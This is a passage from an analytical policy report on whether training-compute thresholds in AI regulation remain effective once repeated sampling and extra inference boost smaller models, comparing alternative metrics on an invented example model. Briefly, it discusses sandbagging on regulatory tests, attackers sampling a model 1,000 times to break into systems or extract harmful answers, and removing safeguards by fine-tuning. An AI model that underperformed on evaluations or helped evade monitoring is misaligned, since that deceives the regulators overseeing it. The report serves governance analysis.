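Heim and Koessler would not accept the first premise as it stands. They regard training compute as only a rough guide to risk, so they want a threshold to work as an initial filter that selects models that might be dangerous. Closer examination should then decide which safeguards each model needs. A developer may have to take precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the parameters against theft, but should be free to drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and assesses the risk thoroughly only if it does.

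Even some critics accept this limited role. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article, considers thresholds adequate for making sure leading companies talk to the US government, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposes costs on developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a duty to register a model does little harm even if the threshold is crude, whereas a ban on deploying certain models would need a careful cost-benefit analysis. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also oppose using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

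The threshold in the EU's AI Act has a somewhat larger role, because providers of models above it must also reduce risks. Heim and Koessler find this acceptable if the code of practice ties specific measures to evaluation results.

Their view of the threshold as a filter also explains why they would count only pre-training compute. The scaling laws that justify a threshold relate performance to pre-training compute, and Heim and Koessler see no comparable evidence for a total that includes other compute. They think a regulator should consider what finished products can do when choosing the threshold, and could then set it about ten times lower to leave room for future techniques. At the exchange rates given earlier, that margin would offset roughly 14 to 100 times as much inference. It would cover a product that reasons for longer, but not a user who makes 10,000 attempts at a task where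 those rates still hold.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too unstable for a threshold to work even as a filter. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that use compute after training, including best-of-N sampling. Lawmakers also did not justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The revoked US order's lower threshold for biological models illustrates the danger of guessing, because the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing much riskier than earlier models.

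Some of this evidence comes from Hooker, who compares models by their parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. By the formula from the first section, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training a 180-billion-parameter model on 670 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used just as much training compute.

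Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay gives too little weight to the limited function of thresholds. Their reply addresses only the error of selecting a harmless model, where later tests can show that the model is harmless and the only consequences are the testing and some temporary precautions. But no test follows when the filter leaves out a dangerous model, so nobody corrects the mistake. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

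A threshold exists to select models that may be dangerous, so that someone examines them. It fails at this when nobody has to examine a dangerous model, so the argument against thresholds still holds with this more accurate first premise.

### Whether it matters that larger models gain as well

Several comparisons support the premise that extra inference lets smaller models catch up. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's presentation for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used a new inference technique to match o3-mini. It also cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times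 as many tokens.

None of these comparisons shows a model below a threshold becoming dangerous. They use ordinary benchmarks, and much of R1's performance comes from reasoning training, which does count toward the thresholds. Caparelli Piochi describes a sub-threshold cyber agent that tests attacks and looks up newly published vulnerabilities, but the agent is hypothetical. The premise that a sub-threshold model could become dangerous is most plausible for tasks like this, where attempts are easy to check, and much less certain for biological weapons.

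Defenders of thresholds reply that larger models also benefit from extra inference. Heim and Koessler expect enhancements after pre-training to make models more capable, but not to let a model skip several generations of training, and they note that some techniques work better with larger models. MIRI's analysis of public test results supports the defenders, since models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. If extra inference doesn't change how models rank, a threshold still selects the most capable ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, so regulators should focus on those.

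But the harm a model can do depends on its absolute ability. Suppose an attack requires a model that scores at least 60 on some test. With one attempt, a small model scores 40 and a large one 55, so neither is good enough. With 1,000 attempts, the small model scores 65 and the large one 80. The ranking and the gap are unchanged, but an attacker now has two suitable models, and the threshold may cover only one of them. Goemans and colleagues also argue that as widely accessible models become more capable, more people can cause serious harm, even if frontier models are still the most capable.

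The ranking may not hold in practice either, because MIRI compared models at equal token budgets. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can choose a much larger budget than a company allows for its best model. The open model could then outperform the company's model despite having less training.

Still, knowing which models are most capable gives regulators some warning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, suggests that responsible frontier development could give people time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A regulator who tested the largest models with generous inference budgets would learn what users of smaller models might soon be able to do. Extra inference shortens this warning period, since those users do not have to wait for a better small model.

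How well the ranking reply works also depends on the law. It fits the EU's relative standard for high-impact capabilities, but not California's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to actual harm. Under that definition, a threshold misses any dangerous model that falls below it, no matter how many other models are more capable.

### Whether another rule applies

The premise that no other rule applies is largely true in California and New York. Neither state's law lets an official bring a model below 10^26 FLOP under the stricter duties. Ordinary liability law still applies, but only after someone has suffered harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might use training compute as one sign of whether a harm was foreseeable. That could help the developer of a small model, though published research on repeated sampling would make it harder for the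 developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

In the EU, the premise is formally false, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. This route may matter less in practice, according to Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, because the AI Office has too few resources to examine every general-purpose model and the threshold gives it a definite cutoff for deciding where to look. Caputo therefore expects the threshold to play a larger role than the word "presumption" suggests. Routes other than the threshold work best while officials have only a few leading companies to track. If extra inference lets many more companies offer very capable systems, officials will find it harder to notice the models that warrant scrutiny.

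The apparent lack of designations so far fits Caputo's prediction, but it is weak evidence because it could also mean that no model below the threshold has qualified.

Later evaluation cannot by itself catch the gains that a threshold misses. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to test enhanced versions of a model periodically, but only for models above the threshold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques and reassess released models when one appears. The developer of a small open model could do this voluntarily, but if it found a danger, it could not recall the copies already downloaded.

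Adding a measure of inference compute to the law would be difficult too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recognises the effect of best-of-N sampling and suggests that compute per use could help indicate capability. But developers rarely publish the necessary data, new techniques keep making inference more efficient, and researchers know less about how inference compute relates to capability than about how training compute does.

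### Problems that would remain without sampling

Even if every user drew only one answer, training compute would be an imperfect guide. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers raises three objections to current compute metrics:

- **Unequal effects.** Reasoning training can improve a model far more per FLOP than further pre-training, but a simple total gives both the same weight.
- **Uncounted development work.** The usual total leaves out distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Generating synthetic data for the model phi-4, for example, took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training.
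- **Conditions of use.** A model's capability also depends on its inference budget, its tools and the software around it. Claude Code makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by giving them access to tools and databases.

Better accounting could reduce the errors that arise because training methods have unequal effects and some development work goes uncounted. The EU already counts private synthetic data, and a law could give more weight to reasoning training. But nobody yet knows what the weights should be, because the effects of different training methods depend on one another. Better accounting would not solve the problem of varying conditions of use, because a model's training records can't show which tools and inference budget a later user will choose.

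The writers still see advantages in compute metrics, which are available early, open to outside checks, and comparable across companies. The most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear in the models with the most compute, so the metrics could identify models that deserve scrutiny without predicting exactly what they can do.

That is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter, but Epoch AI warns that if the counted compute becomes a smaller part of what makes models capable, it may no longer identify even the leading models. This would also weaken the reply that the ranking of models still holds, because that reply assumes that training compute still puts them in roughly the right order.

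### A user with one million dollars

Suppose an attacker has $1 million and wants to find a way to break into one program. They download the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and test each attempted attack on a private copy of the program. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $1 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for five billion answers of 2,000 tokens, or 500 million if the chips run at a tenth of the assumed efficiency.

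Adding the attacker's compute to the training compute gives 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the European threshold, so counting it would not solve the problem. If this much sampling makes the model dangerous, the threshold is at fault, because it exempted the developer from testing what such an attacker could do.

Lowering the threshold would help only up to a point. When a model's answers are easy to check, extra inference compute may replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Lowering the European threshold by that much would put it at 10^22 FLOP, below the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. More than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, so regulators would have far more models than they could test thoroughly. MIRI has proposed requiring approval for training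 runs above 10^22 FLOP, but as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

If the attacker uses an open model above the threshold instead, any failure lies in the testing, because the developer had to evaluate the model and could have asked what someone with $1 million might achieve with it. Goemans and colleagues report that developers are increasingly asking what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time. They also consider having cloud companies watch for unusual surges in inference, but they doubt that an attacker's use would stand out. An attacker with their own chips would avoid such monitoring.

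### A frontier model sold with a larger budget

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, tests it with 2.5 million tokens per task and sells a mode that uses up to 50 million. An increase of this size lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The developer's tests could therefore seriously understate what customers can do with the model.

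The threshold has worked in this case, because the model is above both the European and the US figures. The problem is in the testing, and moving the threshold would not fix it. Caparelli Piochi calls this problem "evaluation staleness" and separates it from "threshold decoupling", in which a model below the threshold matches frontier models. The proposed remedy for staleness is to test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available to customers.

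A developer that runs the model itself can do this because it sets the limit, and it can test again before raising that limit. Once the parameters are public, there is no such limit, and the evaluator has to estimate how much a determined user could afford, as with the attacker with $1 million.

### A model that never leaves the company

A developer might also train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and let only its own researchers use it, with thousands of copies running at once. Training compute is a particularly useful trigger in this case because the developer can estimate it before anyone uses the model. The number of users would be a poor substitute because, as Heim and Koessler point out, it may not reflect risks that arise before release, such as the theft of a model.

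If the law requires tests only at release, the fault is in the testing, which comes too late. The inference budget for the tests also matters, because researchers inside the company may be able to use far more chips on one task than any customer could afford. A test at the customers' limit could therefore understate what the model can do for those researchers.

If the internal model's training compute is below the threshold, the threshold can fail just as it did with the attacker, though the company may have much more compute. An exception is when the company uses the model's answers to train a successor. Ord treats the inference that produces these answers as part of a larger training programme, and under the EU's rules its compute can count towards the successor's total and bring the successor above the threshold.

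## Which other metrics have been proposed

Proposals to replace or supplement training-compute thresholds use compute, test results, money, numbers of users, the size of a company or the way people use a model. Five questions make them comparable:

- Does the metric register gains from repeated sampling?
- Can a developer know the result before release?
- Can outsiders check it?
- How could a company game it?
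- Who bears the burden?

Training compute fails the first test but does fairly well on the others. Erben and colleagues explain that a regulator could check a declared figure by asking for two estimates, one based on hardware and one on parameters, and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false declaration. The regulator could also ask cloud companies for their records, although about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and a developer could split a training run among several companies.

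The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is a test case for all the proposals. Suppose its developer has annual revenue of $200 million and 300,000 users in the EU, including 2,000 businesses. The developer gave the model some reasoning training and sells it in two modes, one that makes a single attempt and one that makes 1,000. The scores in this table are invented.

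| Test | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 70% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 42% | 48% |
| MATH level 5 (hardest competition problems in the set) | 47% | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 80% | 90% |
| Breaking into practice computer systems | 12% | 61% |
| Giving a harmful answer to a dangerous request | 0.1% | 63% |

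In the first four rows, the software must pick one answer, either by vote or, for programs, by running them on the examples in the task. Counting an MMLU-Pro question as solved if any of 1,000 answers was right would be pointless, because 1,000 random guesses among ten options almost always include the right one. For the break-in tasks, any success counts because an attacker can see which attempt worked. The last row gives the chance of at least one harmful answer if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing one.

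### Adding inference to the compute count

The simplest revision keeps the training threshold and adds a lower one for some models. Ord suggests covering all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. The example model meets both conditions for the lower threshold, and its developer knows this before release. Outsiders can estimate the pre-training compute in the usual way, but they would find it harder to check the post-training because few developers describe it in detail.

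Ord himself objects that a second threshold would add complexity and blur the clear boundary that makes the current rules effective. A more serious problem is that repeated sampling needs no special post-training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which gained so much from extra attempts at software bugs, was not a reasoning model. A developer could skip reasoning training to avoid the lower threshold, and customers could still sample 1,000 answers from the model. If nearly all developers include reasoning training, the rule amounts to a single threshold of 10^24 FLOP and burdens many small firms. The rule would, however, cover the models best able to use very long attempts, which produced large gains in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

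Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a single number that includes both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They leave the weights a and b open. Setting a = 1 and b = 0.5 would match the published tradeoff for repeated sampling when answers are easy to verify, in which two orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute. With logarithms to base 10, the example model then scores 24.8 + 0.5 × 14.4 = 32.0 for one answer and 24.8 + 0.5 × 17.4 = 33.5 for 1,000. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP that used the same compute per answer would score 32.2 for one answer. If the legal threshold were set at 32.2, the example model would cross it with three attempts per question.

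The formula therefore accounts for sampling, but the amount of inference compute to enter isn't fixed in advance. A developer doesn't know before release how much its customers will use on average. It knows the highest limit it plans to offer, but it can change that limit at any time, and an open model has no limit. If a regulator instead prescribed the same inference compute for every model, the second term would be the same for all of them, and the score would rank models by training compute alone.

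The score also depends heavily on the choice of weights. With b = 0.5, 1,000 attempts give the example model the same score as one trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With b = 0.7, Ord's rule of thumb, the equivalent is 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in samples, even on tasks without a good verifier, where extra samples soon stop helping. With b = 0.5, the Pythia models that solved no programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts would still have gained two points from those attempts, as much as from a hundredfold increase in training compute.

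Outsiders would need a provider's usage records to check the inference term. A company could also lower its score on paper by selling ten requests of 100 attempts each instead of one request of 1,000. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula imperfect and argue only that including inference would help policymakers avoid underestimating models. Their argument is a reasonable basis for using the formula to decide which commercial products to test first, but it only weakly supports using the formula as a legal threshold.

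### Combining benchmark scores

Capability thresholds measure what a model can do instead of inferring it from compute. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed one for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses many measurements into a few:

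1. The regulator collects the scores of many models on the same set of benchmarks.
2. It subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its spread, so that all benchmarks are on the same scale.
3. It calculates the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.
4. It picks a reference model and uses that model's result as the threshold.

In a trial with 33 models, the regulator's formula would multiply each of four benchmark results, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. After adjusting for scale, each benchmark contributes about a quarter. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model, which sets the threshold at 0.99, but only as an illustration. They considered o1 or Claude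 Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice by July 2025. The example model scores 0.61 with one attempt, which is below the threshold, and 1.41 with 1,000 attempts, which is above it.

Researchers disagree about whether one number can summarise a model's abilities. In the trial, the weighted sum accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and leaving out any one benchmark changed their ranking only slightly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also supports using one number, finding that a single capability score predicts results well across a larger set of 39 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* objects that it is inconsistent to say language models have only one to three underlying abilities while also calling their abilities jagged. It adds that such summaries poorly predict results on new benchmarks or in real use.

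One general score may be enough to identify the most advanced models, which is what the EU's definition requires. It is less suitable for finding a smaller model that is unusually good at something dangerous. The formula does not include the example model's 61% success rate at breaking into computer systems, so a model with the same four benchmark results and no hacking ability would get the same score.

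### The inference budget behind a score

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running MMLU-Pro once and averaging three runs on each of the other three benchmarks. Averaging does not give full credit for a question the model gets right only once, so gains from repeated sampling would not show up in the score. The example model's official score under this protocol is 0.61, even if every customer uses the mode with 1,000 attempts.

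Hobbhahn and colleagues defend simple test conditions by arguing that the regulator needs only the relative differences between models, not each model's best performance. That works if a larger budget would help all models about equally. But in their own trial, DeepSeek-R1, which had matched o1's reported performance, came third from last, behind a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. They acknowledge that their test of R1 was broken and describe the trial as a proof of concept, but a regulator that set one token limit for all models could make the same mistake. It would then most underestimate the models that rely most on inference compute.

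A usable capability threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tokens allowed for each, the tools the model may use and how the software picks the final answer. Ord likewise suggests that evaluators should assume significant inference budgets. If the regulator gives the example model 1,000 attempts, it also has to decide whether the reference model gets 1,000. If both get 1,000, the threshold rises too, and the example model may fall below it again. Ord notes that the EU could adopt capability thresholds under the AI Act, but California could not under SB 53.

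Testing with more attempts also costs more. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if a run costs more than $1,000. At $10 per million tokens, generating 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would cost about $4,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but agent benchmarks use far more tokens per attempt. To limit the burden, the proposal tests models in three steps. A provider first runs MMLU-Pro and can stop if the model scores below 65%. It then runs GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only the remaining models take the more expensive tests. If each step uses single attempts, a model could be dropped early even though it would have passed with more.

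A developer can know its benchmark results before release, but not before training. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could also train or prompt a model to do badly on the tests, known as sandbagging, and that the tested model may differ from the one it later sells. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would hurt a developer's reputation. They also propose that the regulator be allowed to repeat the tests, use hidden questions, and rely on its own result if the model does substantially better in the regulator's tests. These measures would not stop a developer from advertising the score its model gets with 1,000 attempts while reporting the official single-attempt score, since both scores would be accurate.

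Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might already be too easy for the best models in May 2025, and they recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. These revisions would make the threshold harder to plan around than a fixed number of FLOP.

### Adding safety benchmarks

A general capability score does not show whether a model will help with an attack. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) therefore proposes that regulators combine capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test for particular kinds of harm. All general-purpose models would first take cheap capability tests and some tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and models intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would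 then take more expensive tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The main objection is that many of these tests are not ready. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity tests as quite mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, many of them narrow. Language models wrote the questions for some of them, which can make the results unreliable. Vanschoren proposes funding better tests and setting up an expert group to keep them current.

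Safety benchmarks need a stated limit on attempts, just as capability benchmarks do. The example model would pass a single-attempt test that allowed 1% harmful answers, yet a user who repeated a request 1,000 times would probably get a harmful answer. The order of the tests also matters. If the first round allows only one attempt per question, the example model may never be tested for cyberattacks, the area where extra attempts make it most dangerous.

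### Training cost and number of users

A threshold in money would be easier for the public to understand than one in FLOP. At the earlier estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, training the example model cost about $4.4 million. A cost threshold measures almost the same thing as a compute threshold, so it also misses the gains from repeated sampling.

A cost threshold also requires someone to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count, and companies could shift expenses between projects. Computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so after five years $7 million would buy 4.5 times as much. Erben and colleagues consider this less of a problem if the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models, because then it should rise anyway. They conclude that a cost threshold is feasible but has little advantage over a compute threshold.

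Another proposed metric is a model's reach, or number of users. The AI Act already lists reach as a criterion for designating a model, and presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) explain how a regulator could measure reach. Companies that host models would report each month how many people had sent each model more than a set number of requests, counting registered accounts where possible and internet addresses otherwise. The regulator would add up the hosts' reports. Reach would matter only for models with millions of users.

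Röttger and colleagues propose measuring a model's reach, which counts a person who draws 1,000 samples to plan an attack as one user, the same as someone who asks for recipes. They leave out people who run a model privately on their own hardware, so an attacker who did this with an open model would not count at all. They would not see this as a failure, because they propose reach for a different risk, which is that a widely used model with a political or cultural bias can gradually influence a whole society even if its capabilities are ordinary. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

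Reach is also unknown before release, and outsiders cannot work it out from downloads or surveys, so the regulator would have to trust the hosts' reports. A developer could keep each version's count low by replacing its model every few months. Perhaps several hundred hosting companies would have to report, including some that have never trained a model.

### Rules for companies instead of models

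A rule can also apply to a company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). This kind of rule needs its own trigger, such as revenue, research spending or the number of chips a company controls. The revenue tests in California and New York only partly follow this approach, since they apply only to companies that have also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

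Ord sees possible gains before a model's release as a reason for company-level rules. A developer could use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train a successor to give equally good answers without it, and repeat the cycle many times. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way and within 36 hours was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord doubts that the method will transfer easily to language models. If it does, a company's best model could improve greatly without outsiders knowing, because the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a model reaches the market. A company-level rule could require regular reports on internal models and on plans to improve them.

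Such a rule would address gains from sampling well at large companies. It could cover every model they run, including those below the compute threshold, and every mode they sell. A company would know in advance that the rule applied, and outsiders could check its revenue and spending against audited accounts. A company might try to avoid the rule by moving a project into a separate firm, so the law would have to count affiliates together.

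The strongest objection is that larger companies do not always have more dangerous models. The example company, with $200 million in revenue, falls below a $500 million threshold no matter how well its model breaks into computers. A giant retailer that trains a harmless model could exceed it. One answer is to use company size only to decide who must report, and test results to decide who must do more. That would spare the retailer most of the burden but still leave out the example company.

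Computing capacity is a better trigger than revenue for regulating inference because the same chips can train a model or run it. Erben and colleagues note that the revoked 2023 US order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, in addition to setting a threshold for training runs. That is the peak speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. The rule would have captured a company's ability to run thousands of copies of an internal model. But an attacker who spent $1 million on chips over a month would have averaged about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly 0.5% of the reporting threshold.

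### Duties at the point of use

A law could place duties on whoever runs a model, instead of deciding in advance which models are dangerous. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for this: six for monitoring use, seven for verifying what providers claim, and seven for restricting what users and models can do. Commercial services already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need further research, and one, measuring the energy and cost of each request for regulatory purposes, is still speculative.

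Providers count the tokens in each request and list reasoning tokens separately, mostly for billing. They identify customers by account and limit how much each can send. A law could address repeated sampling by requiring providers to keep these records and look more closely at customers who make thousands of attempts at one dangerous task.

Such a customer is hard to recognise. The example model uses 2 million tokens to produce 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, while a business that asks for 10,000 ordinary answers a day uses ten times as many. Token counts alone would not distinguish the two, so the provider would have to read the requests. Ansari notes that monitoring at this level affects users' privacy more than monitoring training runs does. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts.

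Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms depend on cooperation. He rated each one against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles: developer, company running the model, user, and person who modifies it. Across the twenty mechanisms, 154 pairings of mechanism and adversary apply, and he judged the protection adequate in only 38. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the platform may survive.

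Ansari's readiness ratings show only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, he rates reports of capability tests as ready, but companies write these reports themselves and no outsider has to confirm them. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would be much stronger, but it still needs research. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly with Ansari on five, and was more cautious on the other two.

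Caparelli Piochi concentrates on inference and proposes three reforms:

- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model. Regulators would check this against signed technical specifications and usage logs.
- Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that largest budget.
- For high-risk uses, providers would keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

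With these reforms, evaluators would test the example model at 1,000 attempts if the provider's software made them all within one call. But if a customer wrote a short program that called the model 1,000 times, each call would stay within a declared budget of one attempt. Caparelli Piochi recognises that an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task. Declaring a budget per task or per customer would therefore fit the problem better, but it would be harder to enforce because a provider often can't tell which calls belong to the same task.

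He proposes adding the reforms to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes. The Code's safety chapter, which already commits its signatories to realistic testing, applies only to models with systemic risk. An annex to that chapter would not cover the example model unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk. The EU could instead add the budget declaration to the technical documentation that most providers of general-purpose models must keep. The Commission would then at least learn which smaller models providers sell with very large budgets.

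Caparelli Piochi argues that none of the reforms requires a research breakthrough. This is convincing for declarations and tests, but less so for the logs, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer. He acknowledges that this is an open problem. For open models, he offers only a statement in the model's published description, which does not bind anyone who downloads it.

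### The example model under each rule

The table applies every proposal to the example model. The thresholds for the break-in test and the safety benchmark are invented, as are the scores. The benchmark rows apply if the regulator tests with the stated number of attempts.

| Rule | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | Known before release? | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Developers of the largest models |
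| Lower line of 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use high inference | Covered | Covered | Yes | Most developers of reasoning models |
| Weighted sum above 32.2 | Not covered (32.0) | Covered (33.5) | Only if someone fixes the budget | Developers, perhaps also customers |
| Combined benchmark score of at least 0.99 | Not covered (0.61) | Covered (1.41) | Yes, after training | All providers, in steps |
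| Break-in test, line at 50% | Not covered (12%) | Covered (61%) | Yes, after training | Developers or official testers |
| Safety benchmark, line at 1% harmful answers | Not covered (0.1%) | Covered (63%) | Yes, after training | Mainly providers of capable models |
| Training cost above $7 million | Not covered ($4.4 million) | Not covered | Yes | Developers of the largest models |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Not covered (2,000) | Not covered | No | Companies that host models |
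| Company revenue above $500 million | Not covered ($200 million) | Not covered | Yes | The largest companies |
| Declared budget, with tests at the maximum | Tested at 1,000 | Tested at 1,000 | Yes, until the provider raises it | Providers that run models |
| Token records and rate limits | 2,000 tokens on record | 2 million tokens on record | No | Providers that run models |

The lower compute threshold covers the example model in both columns because of its reasoning training, not because anyone measured what 1,000 attempts add. Without that training, the model would not be covered, though it could still gain from sampling. The four rules whose result changes from "not covered" to "covered" all depend on someone choosing 1,000 as the number of attempts to test or enter. If the regulator chose ten, the combined benchmark score might stay below the threshold, and the developer would have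 no further duties under that rule.

A regulator could combine two of the rules, using the lower compute threshold, which is easy to apply, to select models for testing and then a break-in test with 1,000 attempts to decide which developers must take precautions. Developers of harmless models would pay for the test but for little else. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler have in mind, but with a lower threshold and a stated inference budget for the follow-up tests.

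If the developer published the model's parameters, the measures in the last two rows would lose most of their effect, because no provider would count tokens or limit attempts. The tests before release would still work, but evaluators would have to base the number of attempts on what an attacker could afford. At the chip prices used earlier, 1,000 answers from this model cost about 20 cents.
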